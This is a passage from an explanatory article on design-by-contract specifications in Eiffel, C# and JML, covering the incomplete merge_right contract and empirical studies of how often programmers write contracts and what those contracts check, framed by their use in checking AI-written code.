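# The contracts and assertions programmers write, and what they suggest about specifications for AI-written code

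## What contracts and assertions are, and what a complete one would say

A contract is a set of conditions that a programmer attaches to a piece of code, stating what must be true before the code runs and after it finishes. An assertion is simpler, a Boolean (true-or-false) condition that the programmer expects to hold at one point in the code. Both are specifications, which state what a program should achieve, not how it should do so. Unlike a requirements document, they sit inside the program, mostly in the program's own notation, so tools can test the program against them.

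Bertrand Meyer designed the language Eiffel around this idea, which he called Design by Contract, and C# and Java later got their own contract notations. Now that language models write code, contracts have a new use, because someone who did not write the code, and may not want to read all of it, can write down the conditions it must meet and have a tool check the code against them. The check is only as thorough as those conditions, and the contracts programmers have already written are evidence of what such conditions tend to be.

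### The parts of a contract

The official Eiffel documentation, in its introduction *I2E*, explains contracts with a bank account. Its deposit routine, with a new second line in the postcondition, looks roughly like this (a routine is what other languages call a method or a function):

```
deposit (amount: INTEGER)
    require
        amount >= 0
    ensure
        balance = old balance + amount
        owner = old owner
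```

The condition after `require` is the precondition, which the caller must make sure is true when it calls the routine. The conditions after `ensure` form the postcondition, which the routine must make sure is true when it returns. Each line is a clause, and several clauses are treated as if joined by "and". `old` stands for the value an expression had when the routine began. Without it, a postcondition could describe only the final state, so it couldn't express "the balance has grown by the amount", which compares the balance before and after.

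The clause about the owner is a frame condition, a statement of what a routine leaves unchanged. Frame conditions can look too obvious to write, but a contract without them can accept faulty code. A York University lecture gives the example of a bank with accounts for Bill and Steve and a routine that deposits money for a named customer. The routine's postcondition requires that the number of accounts stay the same and that the named customer's balance rise by the right sum. The code is correct, but the lecture labels the contract incomplete. A different implementation could credit Bill and empty Steve's account in the same call and still satisfy both clauses.

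A class invariant applies to the whole class rather than to one routine. For the account it is `balance >= minimum_balance`, and it must hold whenever other code can use the object, which means after its creation and after every call to a public routine. It may be temporarily false while a routine is running. The invariant also explains conditions elsewhere in the class. For example, the withdrawal routine in *I2E* has a precondition that the sum be no larger than the balance minus the minimum. The routine's postcondition requires the balance to fall by exactly that sum, so the precondition keeps the invariant true afterwards.

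Two simple kinds of clause are very common in real contracts. A presence check requires only that data exists, such as a reference that is not null, a string that is not blank, or a collection that is not empty. A range check requires only that a number lies within fixed limits, as in `amount >= 0`, or that an index is in bounds.

Preconditions and postconditions together form a conditional, often called assume-guarantee: if the precondition holds at the call, the postcondition must hold at the return. The routine is at fault only when the precondition is true and the postcondition is false. If a caller tries to deposit minus 50, the caller has broken the contract, and the routine is not at fault for whatever it then does to the balance. Testing tools follow the same rule. *An overview of JML tools and applications* (Burdy, Cheon and colleagues, 2004) describes a Java tool that runs a method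 on test data, discards any case in which the data violate the method's precondition, and counts any other violation as a failure of the method. Used this way, the contract is what testers call an oracle, which is whatever decides whether a program's output is right.

An ordinary postcondition covers normal returns. The Java and C# notations have separate clauses for a routine that ends by throwing an exception. Burdy and colleagues give the example of a payment method that must leave the balance unchanged when it throws an exception.

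### Three notations and two ways of checking

Contracts are part of the Eiffel language. A developer can switch on checking for preconditions alone or for other contracts too, and a false condition then raises an exception that shows where the program went wrong. Eiffel's documentation tools also copy the contracts into the description of a class that other programmers read.

Microsoft researchers built Code Contracts, a C# library that lets programmers write contracts as calls at the start of a method, and tools to check them. The project's page, Microsoft's *Code Contracts*, is now an archive. Versions of .NET from .NET 5 on do not support the library, and Microsoft's *Code contracts (.NET Framework)* points developers to nullable reference types instead. These let a compiler warn about a reference that may be null, but they cannot express what a method should compute.

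The Java Modeling Language (JML) puts contracts in Java comments that begin with @, so that ordinary compilers skip them and special tools read them. It combines Eiffel's approach with an older tradition of specification by mathematical models. Burdy and colleagues point out that JML's "for all" and "there exists" operators, along with fields that exist only for specification, make precise and complete contracts easier to write than they typically are in Eiffel. JML is still under development, and Cok, Leavens and Ulbrich issued a draft of the second edition of the *Java Modeling Language (JML) Reference Manual* in April 2026.

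| | Eiffel | C# Code Contracts | JML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | `require` | `Contract.Requires` | `requires` |
| Postcondition | `ensure` | `Contract.Ensures` | `ensures` |
| Class invariant | `invariant` | `Contract.Invariant` | `invariant` |
| Value on entry | `old` | `Contract.OldValue` | `\old` |
| Frame condition | no keyword; written with `old` | no keyword; written with `OldValue` | `assignable` |

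All three notations allow two kinds of check. In runtime checking, the program evaluates its contracts as it runs and reports any that are false. This takes little effort and no mathematics, but it covers only the runs that take place. Static verification examines the program text without running it and tries to show that the contract holds on every possible run. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes how the Java tool OpenJML translates the code and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, which tries to prove each formula for all inputs. No method can settle the question for every program, so these tools trade automation against the difficulty of the properties they can handle. They also need extra annotations inside the code, such as a condition that stays true on each pass through a loop.

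At run time, an inline assertion is one more test, but a static verifier must prove it. *A New Interaction Concept for Interactive and Autoactive Program Verification* (2026) contrasts assertions with JML's assumptions, which the verifier accepts without proof. A false assumption can therefore let incorrect code pass verification.

Frame conditions also matter because static verification depends on them. When a verifier reaches a call to another routine, it typically uses that routine's contract and ignores its body. If the contract for `deposit` had no clause about the owner, the verifier could not conclude that the account still belonged to the same person after the call. An incomplete contract on one routine therefore limits what can be proved about every routine that calls it. Schiller, Donohue and colleagues, in *Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications*, found frame conditions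 in a C# project whose developer used the static checker, which needs them to reason about calls.

### Stronger and weaker conditions

Condition A is stronger than condition B if A implies B and B does not imply A. For the deposit, let A be `balance = old balance + amount` and let B be `balance >= old balance`. A implies B because the precondition rules out negative amounts. B does not imply A, because a routine that receives 50 and credits only 20 satisfies B but violates A.

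A weaker postcondition therefore accepts more programs. If a program satisfies A, every run from a permitted starting state ends with A true. Since A implies B, each run also ends with B true, so the program satisfies B as well. The routine that credits 20 satisfies B but not A. The weakest postcondition, `true`, accepts every program. B is a partial specification, which means that some wrong results also satisfy it.

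A stronger precondition, by contrast, makes fewer calls valid, so the routine has to handle fewer cases and its callers have to meet more requirements. *Contracts in Practice* (2012) illustrates this with a routine that adds a number to a list of measurements and later gains the precondition that the number be non-negative. The routine becomes harder to test because more test inputs are invalid, but mistakes in the code that calls it become easier to catch.

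Deciding whether one condition implies another is undecidable in general, so nobody can measure strength directly across a large body of code. *Contracts in Practice* uses the number of clauses as a proxy. Adding a clause without changing the others never weakens a condition, and it strengthens the condition unless the others already implied the new clause. The count is much less reliable for comparing contracts that different people wrote in different styles.

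### The merge_right routine

Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012), in *What Good Are Strong Specifications?*, describe a real bug that a sensible but incomplete contract failed to catch. They found it in `merge_right`, a routine in the linked-list class of Eiffel's standard data structure library, while testing the library against stronger contracts than it came with.

An Eiffel list has a cursor, a marker that a program moves along the elements. The cursor's position, `index`, runs from 1 to the number of elements, `count`. It is 0 when the cursor is before the first element and `count + 1` when the cursor is after the last. `merge_right` inserts a second list immediately to the right of the cursor. If the current list holds the letters b-a-r-t with the cursor on the r, and the other list holds o-n-e, the result is b-a-r-o-n-e-t.

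The library's precondition has three clauses. The cursor must not be after the list, because there is no position to its right; the other list must exist, which is a presence check; and it must not be the same list as the current one. Polikarpova and colleagues judged this sufficient and left it alone. The postcondition has two:

```
count = old count + old other.count
index = old index
```

The lengths must add up, and the cursor must stay where it was. These requirements are correct, and they would catch a routine that merged only part of the second list or left the cursor in the wrong place.

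Now let the current list be "fold", with the cursor before the first letter, and let the other list be "un". The right answer is "unfold". When the cursor was at 0, the library's code inserted the new list at the second position instead of the first, producing "funold". That list has four plus two letters, and its cursor is still at 0. Both clauses hold, so the wrong answer satisfies the ordinary postcondition. Six copies of the letter x would also satisfy it, as would all 720 orderings of the letters in "unfold".

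The complete version replaces the two clauses with one clause and a frame condition. In words: the new sequence of elements is the old sequence up to the cursor, followed by the other list's sequence, followed by the rest of the old sequence. As a formula, with s for the old sequence, t for the other list's sequence, i for the cursor position and s′ for the new sequence:

```
s′ = front(s, i) + t + tail(s, i + 1)
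```

`front(s, i)` is the first i elements, `tail(s, i + 1)` is everything from position i + 1 on, and `+` joins sequences end to end. In the failing case, i is 0 and t is "un", so the front is empty, the tail from position 1 is all of "fold", and the formula yields only "unfold". With this postcondition in place, a testing tool found the bug automatically.

The frame condition, `modify sequence`, allows the routine to change only the current list's sequence of elements. The routine therefore must not change the cursor or the contents of the other list. The ordinary contract protected the cursor but not the other list's contents.

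The complete contract is stronger by the definition above, since it implies both ordinary clauses but they don't imply it. If the old list has length n and the other has length m, the new sequence has i elements from the front of the old list, m from the other list and n − i from the old list's tail, for a total of n + m. This gives the length clause, and the frame condition gives the clause that keeps the cursor in place. The converse fails because "funold" is a counterexample. The number of clauses is an unreliable measure of strength, since the stronger postcondition here has one clause and the weaker has two.

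### When a specification is complete

*Specifying Reusable Components* (Polikarpova, Furia and Meyer, 2010) gives a way to tell whether a specification is complete, meaning that nothing is missing from it. The method starts with a model, a mathematical object that captures everything a user of the class can find out about it through its public routines. Two objects count as equal if a user cannot tell them apart through any series of public calls. For the linked list, the model is a sequence of elements plus the cursor position. It leaves out the chain of pointers that holds the list together in memory, because users cannot see it.

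A postcondition is then complete if it never leaves a choice. In symbols, for any starting state o that the precondition permits and any two final states p and q:

```
if post(o, p) and post(o, q), then p and q are equal in the model
```

The 2012 version includes the frame explicitly. The postcondition and the frame condition are together complete if they make the final state of the model a function of the initial one, so that each initial state allows only one final state. The ordinary contract of `merge_right` allows many, since it pairs "fold" and "un" with every list of six elements, while the complete contract pairs them only with "unfold". In practice a reader can often check completeness quickly, because a contract is complete if it specifies that each part of the model either equals an expression in the old values or stays the same.

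This definition catches little besides omissions. It requires a postcondition to allow at most one final state but doesn't require it to allow any, so a self-contradictory postcondition, which no program could satisfy, also passes the test.

Completeness also depends on the model. If the list were modelled as a bag, which records how often each element occurs but not in what order, a postcondition that the new bag contain everything from both old bags would fix the final bag exactly. The postcondition would be complete relative to that model, but it would accept "funold", which has the right letters in the wrong order. Polikarpova and colleagues describe the same effect in a pair of library classes. The routine that adds an element to a general collection has a complete postcondition when the model is a bag. A more specialised class inherits the routine but keeps its elements in order, so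 the same postcondition is incomplete there because it does not fix where the new element goes. These models do not cover properties such as running time and memory use.

Some incompleteness is deliberate. A random number generator's contract should not fix its next number. The contract for a common parent class of stacks and queues cannot specify where a new element goes, because stacks and queues treat it differently. Other gaps are harmful. The Eiffel library's general class for tables had no postcondition on the routine that stores a value under a key, so the contract left open what should happen when the key was already in use. Some classes built on it replaced the old value and others, including hash tables, forbade the operation, so a programmer who knew only the general class could not tell which to expect.

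A specification can be complete and still not state what anybody wanted, as Polikarpova, Furia and Meyer acknowledge. A deposit contract with the clause `balance = old balance - amount` and a full frame condition is complete but wrong. A less obvious case would arise if someone wrote the contract for `merge_right` by reading its code, and recorded that with the cursor at 0 the new elements go in at the second position. That contract would be complete, the code would satisfy it, and a static verifier could in principle prove that it does. *Spec-Harness*, which concerns Java specifications written by language models, notes that a successful verification establishes that code and specification agree, but not that the specification means anything useful. Only a person who knows what the code was meant to do, for instance that the answer should have been "unfold", can judge that.

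## How much contract code programmers write

*Are Practitioners Writing Contracts?* (Chalin, 2006) found that 5.0% of the lines of Eiffel it examined were assertions. *Contracts in Practice*, by Christian Estler, Bertrand Meyer and three colleagues, counted routines rather than lines, in 21 Eiffel, C# and Java projects. In 14 of the projects, at least 35% of the public routines had a precondition or a postcondition.

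These results are closer than they look. If a class has ten routines of twelve lines each, and four of them have contracts totaling six lines, then contracts make up 5% of the lines but cover 40% of the routines. The more important difference is that Chalin sampled Eiffel code in general, while Estler's team picked projects because they used contracts.

### Chalin's count of Eiffel lines

When Chalin did his study, researchers were adding contracts to Java, C# and Ada, and he wanted to know whether programmers would use them. He chose Eiffel because it was the only language in active use with contracts built in. Eiffel had supported contracts for two decades, so there was enough code to sample.

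He first gathered free Eiffel software, taking any project that seemed active. Then he advertised in an Eiffel newsletter and on mailing lists for developers willing to contribute. Volunteers ran a script on their own code and uploaded only the resulting counts. Five of the ten submissions were proprietary, and those five supplied 55% of all the lines in the study. The full sample had 85 projects, 48,508 classes and 7.9 million lines.

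The 5.0% is a share of 5.6 million "adjusted" source lines. Removing blank lines and comments from the 7.9 million lines left 5.8 million. Chalin then subtracted Eiffel's indexing lines, which hold documentation such as copyright notices, and added back conditions that programmers had written as comments inside contracts. Of the adjusted lines, 280,187 were assertions, a term he used for contract clauses, inline checks and conditions on loops. About 14,000 of these assertion lines were the conditions written as comments, which no machine can check. Leaving them out lowers the share to about 4.8%.

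Preconditions accounted for 50% of the assertion lines, postconditions for 40%, class invariants for 7.1% and inline checks for 3.1%. Conditions on loops made up the remaining half a percent. Chalin had predicted that programmers would write more assertions in contracts than inline, and they did, by a wide margin. This is partly because an Eiffel programmer can check an argument in the precondition, where a C programmer would write an inline assertion at the top of the function. Preconditions and postconditions both averaged 1.6 lines, although the longest postcondition had 84.

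The assertions were also unevenly spread, and 52.4% of the classes had none. Some of those classes inherit contracts from a parent class, which Chalin's script could not detect. *Contracts in Practice* found that counting inherited routines and contracts raised the typical share of public routines with a contract from 40% to 68% in EiffelBase, the standard data structure library, and from 29% to 83% in GoboStructure, another library. Fewer than half of Chalin's classes may therefore have had no contract at all, but the actual share is unknown.

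Chalin expected the libraries and samples that come with EiffelStudio, the main Eiffel development environment, to have the most assertions, so he reported them separately:

| Category | Projects | Lines (millions) | Assertions as a share of adjusted source lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 5 | 4.4 | 4.2% |
| Open source | 79 | 2.7 | 5.8% |
| EiffelStudio libraries and samples | 1 | 0.9 | 6.7% |
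| All | 85 | 7.9 | 5.0% |

His main worry was that the volunteers might be unusually keen on contracts. He noted that the proprietary code, all of it from volunteers, had a lower share than the open-source code, most of which he had picked himself. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how the companies that ignored his advertisement used contracts. Five submissions also supplied more than half of the lines, so one large company with unusual habits could move the overall figure. Still, most projects fell between 1.5% and 7%, and only two had no assertions at all, which suggests that the 5.0% figure is not a fluke.

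Chalin also concluded that Eiffel code contains more assertions than code in languages without contracts. This part of the study is much weaker because he had no measurements for those languages. He relied on computer scientist Tony Hoare's estimate that 1% of the lines in Microsoft Office were assertions, and on a mean estimate of 3.2% from respondents to an earlier survey by Chalin. Programmers' estimates may be far from the actual counts, and 3.2% isn't much below the 4.2% he measured in proprietary Eiffel code. Even an accurate comparison wouldn't show what caused the difference. As Chalin acknowledged, some programmers may choose Eiffel because they want to write contracts.

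### Twenty-one projects chosen for their contracts

Estler's team looked for open-source projects written in Eiffel, in C# with Code Contracts, or in Java with JML. They included every project they could find that had at least 30 revisions (successive saved versions) and had contracts on at least 5% of its program elements in the latest revisions. Their software then downloaded every revision of each project and extracted the contracts into a database.

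The paper's abstract gives the size of the study as more than 260 million lines. That figure adds up the full text of some 7,700 revisions, so a line that survives unchanged through 1,000 revisions counts 1,000 times. The latest versions of the 21 projects total 830,747 lines, about a tenth of Chalin's total. The 260 million figure is therefore a poor measure of how much different code the researchers saw.

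| Language | Projects | Lines in latest versions | Public routines with a precondition or postcondition (lowest to highest project) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel | 8 | 424,077 | 25% to 90% |
| C# | 7 | 252,230 | 3% to 70% |
| Java | 6 | 154,440 | 2% to 56% |

Each project's share is its median over all its revisions, counting only contracts in the class's own text. The shares range so widely that an average across projects would mean little. The use of class invariants varies as much, with at least a third of classes having one in nine projects and no more than 12% in ten others.

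Programmers in both studies wrote many postconditions as well as preconditions. Chalin counted 83,712 preconditions and 69,144 postconditions. In *Contracts in Practice*, more routines had preconditions than postconditions in ten projects, fewer did in nine, and the shares were equal in two. Preconditions had more clauses on average than postconditions in all but three projects.

Whether programmers prefer preconditions or postconditions seems to depend somewhat on the language. Six projects favoured preconditions by nine percentage points or more, and all six were in C# or Java. Four favoured postconditions by that much, three of them in Eiffel. The researchers suggest that C# and Java programmers write preconditions for the immediate benefit of having fewer cases to handle, while Eiffel programmers have a longer tradition of using contracts for design. With so few projects, this explanation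 is a guess.

In *Program Specification in Practice?*, Pearce found a much stronger preference for postconditions in a module of Whiley, a language built for static verification. The module's nine specified functions averaged 0.6 precondition clauses and 3.0 postcondition clauses. Pearce presents this only as an anecdote, but it makes sense for code of this kind. He wanted a verifier to prove what each function returns, which requires postconditions that state it.

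### Contracts over a project's life

In most of the 21 projects, the share of routines with contracts stabilized after an early period of change. In EiffelBase, a typical case, the share stayed near 40% over more than 19 years, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. Across the sample, the number of routines with contracts rose and fell with the total number of routines. Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently two quantities move together and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was above 0.9 in ten projects. Large redesigns and merges of separately developed code caused the main disruptions.

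Programmers might still write fewer contracts as a project grows, which the researchers call "specification fatigue". In three projects, the testing tool AutoTest and the verification tools Boogie and Dafny, the percentage of routines with contracts tended strongly to fall as the number of routines rose (τ below −0.75). But fatigue isn't the only explanation. Much of the fall in AutoTest came at revision 150, when its developers merged in a large body of code that had fewer contracts. After peaking at 61%, AutoTest's percentage never dropped below 47%. Almost half of the 21 projects showed little or no relation between size and the percentage of routines with contracts. The researchers call the effect small, if it exists at all, and suggest that a mature project with a well-specified core may need fewer new contracts.

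The entry rules may make contracts look more durable than they are. Projects needed contracts in their latest revisions, so the sample excluded any whose developers had tried contracts and then removed them. Two other studies did not require contracts for entry, although they count ordinary argument checks as contracts too. *Contracts in the Wild* (Dietrich, Pearce and colleagues, 2017) found that Java projects that use contracts keep using them and add more as they grow. *Contract Usage and Evolution in Android Mobile Applications* (Ferreira, Mendes and Ferreira, 2024) also found continued use, but the number of methods in the apps grew faster than the number of contracts. This suggests that contracts gradually became sparser, rather than that developers abandoned them.

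*Contracts in Practice* also compares how often contracts and code change. For each project, the researchers counted the revisions in which at least one routine's code changed together with its contract, and those in which at least one routine's code changed while its contract stayed the same. The second type was more common in all 21 projects. If both types were equally likely to be more common in each project, the probability of the same type being more common in all 21 would be 2/2²¹, or about 0.00000095, which is the p-value in the paper.

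Part of this result is expected, because a routine with no contract usually has only code to change, so the researchers repeated the test without such routines. The difference was smaller but still statistically significant (p = 0.005). When contracts changed, they gained clauses more often than they lost them, but this effect was small and, for class invariants, could have been due to chance.

The researchers see stable contracts as a sign of good design, because what callers can rely on stays fixed while programmers improve the code. They also argue that contracts can't drift far from the code, because a false one soon causes an error when somebody runs the program. Pearce suggests instead that contracts rarely need to change because they are far from complete, so the code can change a lot without violating them. In the `merge_right` bug, for example, the library's original postcondition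 holds for both the faulty and the corrected code, so it needs no change, and running the program would never have shown that it was incomplete. Both explanations probably apply to some contracts, but counting changes can't show which applies to a given contract.

### Whom the samples represent

Estler's team screened 44 Java projects that officially used JML, and only six had enough contracts and enough revisions to enter the study. The paper doesn't separate the two reasons for rejection, so the other 38 may have had few contracts, short histories or both. Either way, the six are weak evidence about a typical project that lists itself as a JML user.

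Yannick Moy, who heads static analysis at the tool company AdaCore, made the most detailed criticism of the sample in AdaCore's *Studies of Contracts in Practice* (2014). He looked up who had built each project and concluded that active supporters of formal specification had developed 20 of the 21. By his account:

- All eight Eiffel projects belonged to the EiffelStudio or Gobo libraries, which are the standard libraries and tools of the Eiffel world.
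- All six Java projects came out of work on tools for JML.
- Four of the seven C# projects came from the Microsoft Research group that developed Code Contracts.
- Two more C# projects came from a programmer who had written his own contract library before Code Contracts existed.

The exception was Shweet, a Twitter-style messaging application, which was also the smallest project at 2,352 lines. Several of the other projects are verification tools, and AutoTest comes from the researchers' own group. Moy argued that these developers treat contracts as a goal in themselves, while most projects would use them for other ends, such as quality or documentation. He therefore doubted that the findings would apply to most projects, and thought Chalin's study was better designed.

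*Contracts in Practice* aims to learn from the few projects that have formal specifications, and does not claim to describe ordinary software. It states that the great majority of programs have no such specifications. The researchers admit that many of the developers of the projects they studied favour formal methods, but reply that a study of good practice should look at competent, experienced people. They compare their choice to studies of design patterns that examine software written by experts on design patterns.

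They also ran the same analysis on ten Eiffel projects by students, to check whether these programmers were exceptional. Most of the students had little or no experience of the language. The projects averaged 4,185 lines, took about six weeks each, and had all received good or very good marks. Several of the same trends appeared on a smaller scale, which suggests that writing contracts does not take unusual skill. The student projects are less informative about why programmers write contracts, because students on a software engineering course may do so to please whoever marks the work.

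Given the study's stated aim, Moy's objection doesn't apply to some of the findings. Several projects in the sample kept contracts on a third of their routines for years, which shows that it can be done, but not how common it is. The abstract's figure of more than 33% "for most projects" is partly a result of the rules for choosing projects. Chalin's data gives a rough idea of the bias within Eiffel. The EiffelStudio libraries and samples, which overlap with the Eiffel code that Estler's team studied, had about 1.6 times the share of assertions that Chalin found in proprietary code. So enthusiasts write more contracts, but the Eiffel companies in his sample wrote a good number too.

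Meyer, who designed Eiffel and co-wrote the study, drew a much broader conclusion. He wrote in *New article* that programmers use contracts "as a matter of course" where the programming environment supports them, and especially where the language includes them. Chalin's proprietary code supports this for people who already work in Eiffel, and the students add a little more support because most of them were new to the language. But Eiffel programmers are a small group, and many of them presumably chose the language knowing that it was designed for contracts.

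C# is better evidence of how often programmers write contracts when they did not seek them out. Schiller and colleagues sampled projects from Ohloh, a public index of open-source software. Of the 44,440 C# projects it listed, 90 used Code Contracts, or about one in 500. Those 90 were larger than average but held only 0.6% of the indexed C# code. The same index listed 331 Eiffel projects, fewer than one for every hundred in C#. The true rate for C# may be higher, because Ohloh would have missed closed-source projects and programmers had downloaded the Code Contracts extension more than 49,000 times. Code Contracts was also an add-on, and Meyer's claim is strongest for languages with contracts built in. Even so, the C# figures suggest that programmers will not write contracts just because a tool lets them.

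## What the written contracts check

In the 90 open-source C# projects that Schiller and colleagues studied, nearly three out of four contract clauses check only that some piece of data exists. The projects contained 43,823 clauses in 3.5 million lines of source code, or about one for every 80 lines. Eiffel contracts are more varied, but it takes some work to tell how much more, because the Eiffel studies counted lines or whole contracts instead of clauses. The same contract can score 33% in one unit and 100% in another.

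### Sorting the C# clauses

Schiller and colleagues wrote a program that splits each precondition, postcondition and invariant into clauses at its top-level "and", then assigns each clause to one of 15 types. The types form three groups.

Common-case clauses require what nearly every program expects, such as that data is present, that an index is in bounds, or that a method leaves unrelated variables alone. A typical one is `arg != null`. Repetitive clauses restate a line of the code, as when a method stores its argument in a field and has the postcondition `this.fld == arg`. Application-specific clauses depend on what the particular program does. For example, some methods in the Labs Framework, a library for running demonstrations of other software, have the precondition `this.IsEnabled` because a program may call them only while a demonstration is active.

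The grouping reflects how much of the work of writing contracts a tool could do. A compiler could assume that arguments are not null unless the programmer says otherwise, and a tool could infer a postcondition from an assignment. The researchers argue that developers should spend their time on the application-specific contracts instead.

A clause's group doesn't indicate its strength, however. In the bank account's deposit routine, `amount >= 0` and the clause that specifies the new balance would both count as application-specific. The clause that requires the owner to stay unchanged is a frame condition, so it would count as common-case, although a static verifier needs it. The repetitive clause `this.fld == arg` allows only one value for the field, while the application-specific clause `count >= 0` rules out only negative numbers.

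Of the 43,823 clauses, 29,770 (68%) were preconditions, 11,355 (26%) were postconditions and 2,698 (6%) were invariants. Presence checks made up 32,072 (73%) of the clauses, which is more than the number of preconditions, so some were postconditions or invariants. Another 1,990 clauses were postconditions that repeated the code (18% of all postconditions). The remaining 9,761 clauses (22%) checked other things.

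A presence check is useful in a precondition, where it stops a caller from passing null, but in a postcondition it is a very weak test of the result. Suppose a method should return a customer's unpaid invoices. A postcondition that the result is not null rejects a missing list, but it accepts an empty list or another customer's invoices.

The 73% is calculated over all the clauses together, so a few projects with thousands of clauses could have produced it. The researchers therefore also calculated the shares within each project. The table gives the median and mean of those shares across the 90 projects, with slightly simplified examples.

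| Group | Type of clause | Example | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-case | All types | | 80% | 75% |
| | Not null | `arg != null` | 67% | 66% |
| | String not null or blank | `!string.IsNullOrEmpty(arg)` | 4% | 7% |
| | Collection not empty | `list.Count() > 0` | 0% | 1% |
| | Index in bounds | `idx < list.Count()` | 0% | 1% |
| | Frame condition | `fld == OldValue(fld)` | 0% | 0% |
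| Repetitive | All types | | 0% | 3% |
| | Getter or setter | `fld == arg` | 0% | 2% |
| | Return value | `Result == (fld > 0)` | 0% | 0% |
| Application-specific | All types | | 18% | 22% |
| | Constant | `fld == 3` | 0% | 0% |
| | Lower or upper bound | `count >= 0` | 3% | 6% |
| | State update | `fld > OldValue(fld)` | 0% | 0% |
| | Comparison of expressions | `!arg1.Equals(arg2)` | 3% | 5% |
| | Membership | `list.Contains(elt)` | 0% | 1% |
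| | Indicator of object state | `IsEnabled` | 1% | 5% |
| | Implication | `arg` is null or `arg.Count > 0` | 1% | 2% |
| | Other | `Func(arg1) == Func(arg2)` | 1% | 3% |

A median of 0% means that at least half of the projects had no clauses of that type, or too few to show after rounding. The three types of presence check together average 74% of a project's clauses. They make up almost the same share, 73%, when the clauses from all projects are pooled, so the result does not depend on a few large projects. The gap is larger for repetitive clauses, which average 3% of a project's clauses but make up 4.5% of the pooled total.

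The table probably understates the common-case share somewhat because of the classifier's main biases. The classifier used only the contract, not the method's body, and it put doubtful cases in the application-specific group. For example, it counted `idx >= 0` as a lower bound even when the method used `idx` as an index, which would make the clause a common-case bounds check. It also counted "if x is not null, then x.f is not null" as an implication, though that clause checks only for presence.

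Two other features work in the opposite direction. The program didn't read method bodies, so it presumably recognized repetitive clauses by their form. It could then have counted a postcondition as repetitive for stating the return value as a formula, even if the code computed the value another way. Strong postconditions often take this form, but the repetitive group is too small for such mistakes to change the results much. The count also omitted some conditions that a project had switched off by default. The researchers refined their rules by spot-checking the results, which doesn't give an error rate, so the exact error in the percentages is unknown.

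### Quick Graph, the project with rich contracts

Schiller and colleagues examined four of the 90 projects closely and chose one, Quick Graph, as an example of a well-annotated project. Quick Graph is a library of graph data structures and algorithms. Its developer also works on Pex, a Microsoft tool that generates tests and can use contracts, and a member of the Code Contracts team helped fix some of Quick Graph's contracts. The other three projects were the Labs Framework; Mishra Reader, a client for Google's former news reader; and Sando, a code search engine. The table shows the share of clauses that were application-specific.

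| Project | Preconditions | Postconditions | Invariants | All clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs Framework | 18% | 29% | 18% | 21% |
| Mishra Reader | 13% | 29% | 100% | 18% |
| Sando | 9% | 0% | none written | 8% |
| Quick Graph | 19% | 47% | 73% | 24% |

Mishra Reader's 100% is based on very few invariants. Quick Graph stands out mainly for its postconditions, of which only 23% are common-case clauses, 30% repeat the code and 47% are application-specific. Some of the postconditions describe what an algorithm has done, such as the colour it has assigned to a node.

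Over all its clauses, though, Quick Graph's 24% is barely above the 22% average for the 90 projects, because postconditions make up only about a sixth of its clauses and 81% of its preconditions are common-case. An overall percentage can therefore hide unusually informative postconditions.

The 73% for invariants is less impressive than it looks, because most of them state only that a reference is not null or that a count, such as the number of edges, is not negative. The classifier treats the second type as application-specific. The project also had more precise invariants for two data structures, a heap and a graph that can be followed in both directions, but they were slow to check, so they were off by default and were not counted.

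Elaborate contracts can also require little. The paper prints one Quick Graph postcondition that runs over several lines of C# and calls contracts like it "inscrutable to the untrained eye". The postcondition requires that if the method returns true, its output list exists and, where the edge type allows nulls, contains none. This is a presence check applied to every element, so a method that returned the wrong edges would still satisfy it.

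Quick Graph's contracts also cover little of its code. *Contracts in Practice* found preconditions on 15% of the project's public routines and postconditions on 1%.

### Null checks, `old` and quantifiers in three languages

*Contracts in Practice* measured how many preconditions, postconditions and class invariants contain certain constructs, rather than classifying clauses. The constructs are checks that a reference is not null (`Void` in Eiffel), `old`, and quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"). The table takes each project's median over its revisions and gives the lowest and highest for each language. It leaves out Umbra, a Java project with few contracts of any type, and a few cases in which a project had almost no contracts of the type in question.

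| Share containing the construct | Eiffel | C# | Java with JML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null check, preconditions | 36–93% | 80–96% | 88–100% |
| Null check, postconditions | 7–62% | 34–92% | 28–100% |
| Null check, class invariants | 14–86% | 97–100% (Quick Graph 20%) | 50–77% |
| `old`, postconditions | 0–39% | almost none | 3% at most |
| Quantifier, preconditions and postconditions | almost none | almost none | almost none |
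| Quantifier, class invariants | 2% at most | 10% at most | 9% at most |

The paper concludes that the "overwhelming majority" of contracts involve null checks. That fairly describes preconditions in C# and Java but is too strong for Eiffel. Six of the eight Eiffel projects had null checks in more than half of their preconditions, but only GoboUtility had them in more than half of its postconditions. In EiffelBase, 36% of preconditions, 14% of postconditions and 24% of invariants had null checks.

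A contract that contains a null check may also require much more, but the paper's average contract sizes suggest that many probably don't. The developers of the verification tools Boogie and Dafny know very well what a strong postcondition looks like, yet about 90% of their postconditions contain a null check, and the averages are only 1.02 and 1.04 clauses per postcondition. Most of these postconditions can therefore require little besides a result that is not null. The Java project RCC has postconditions on about half of its public routines, but 89% of them contain a null check, and they average 1.04 clauses. By contrast, postconditions in the Eiffel project GoboTime average 2.28 clauses, and only 29% contain a null check.

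`old` appears in 39% of postconditions in GoboStructure, 29% in GoboTime and 13% in EiffelBase, but in 5% or less in the other five Eiffel projects. So only some Eiffel libraries use it heavily. The median share was zero in every C# project, though it peaked at 10% in the Labs Framework, whose developer wrote frame conditions for the static checker. This is consistent with the classification by Schiller and colleagues, in which frame conditions and state updates each round to 0%.

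A postcondition without `old` is not necessarily weak. As the researchers point out, a routine that only computes a value from its arguments has no earlier state to refer to. A setter's postcondition doesn't need `old` either, because it specifies the new value directly.

Programmers need quantifiers, or something equivalent, to require that a list is sorted or that every invoice in it belongs to one customer. But they hardly used quantifiers in any of the three languages. This was true even in Java, where JML has operators for them, so having the notation does not seem to be enough to get programmers to use it.

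The count misses conditions that a programmer expressed by calling an ordinary method. *Contracts in Practice* gives an example class with the precondition `not data.has (d)`, which contains no quantifier but means that no element of the list equals `d`. Similarly, Sando's developers used C#'s `FindAll` method in one contract to check that no element had a certain property. Such cases are probably too rare to matter much, since membership tests like `list.Contains(elt)` made up only 1% of clauses in the average C# project.

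### Converting between lines, clauses and contracts

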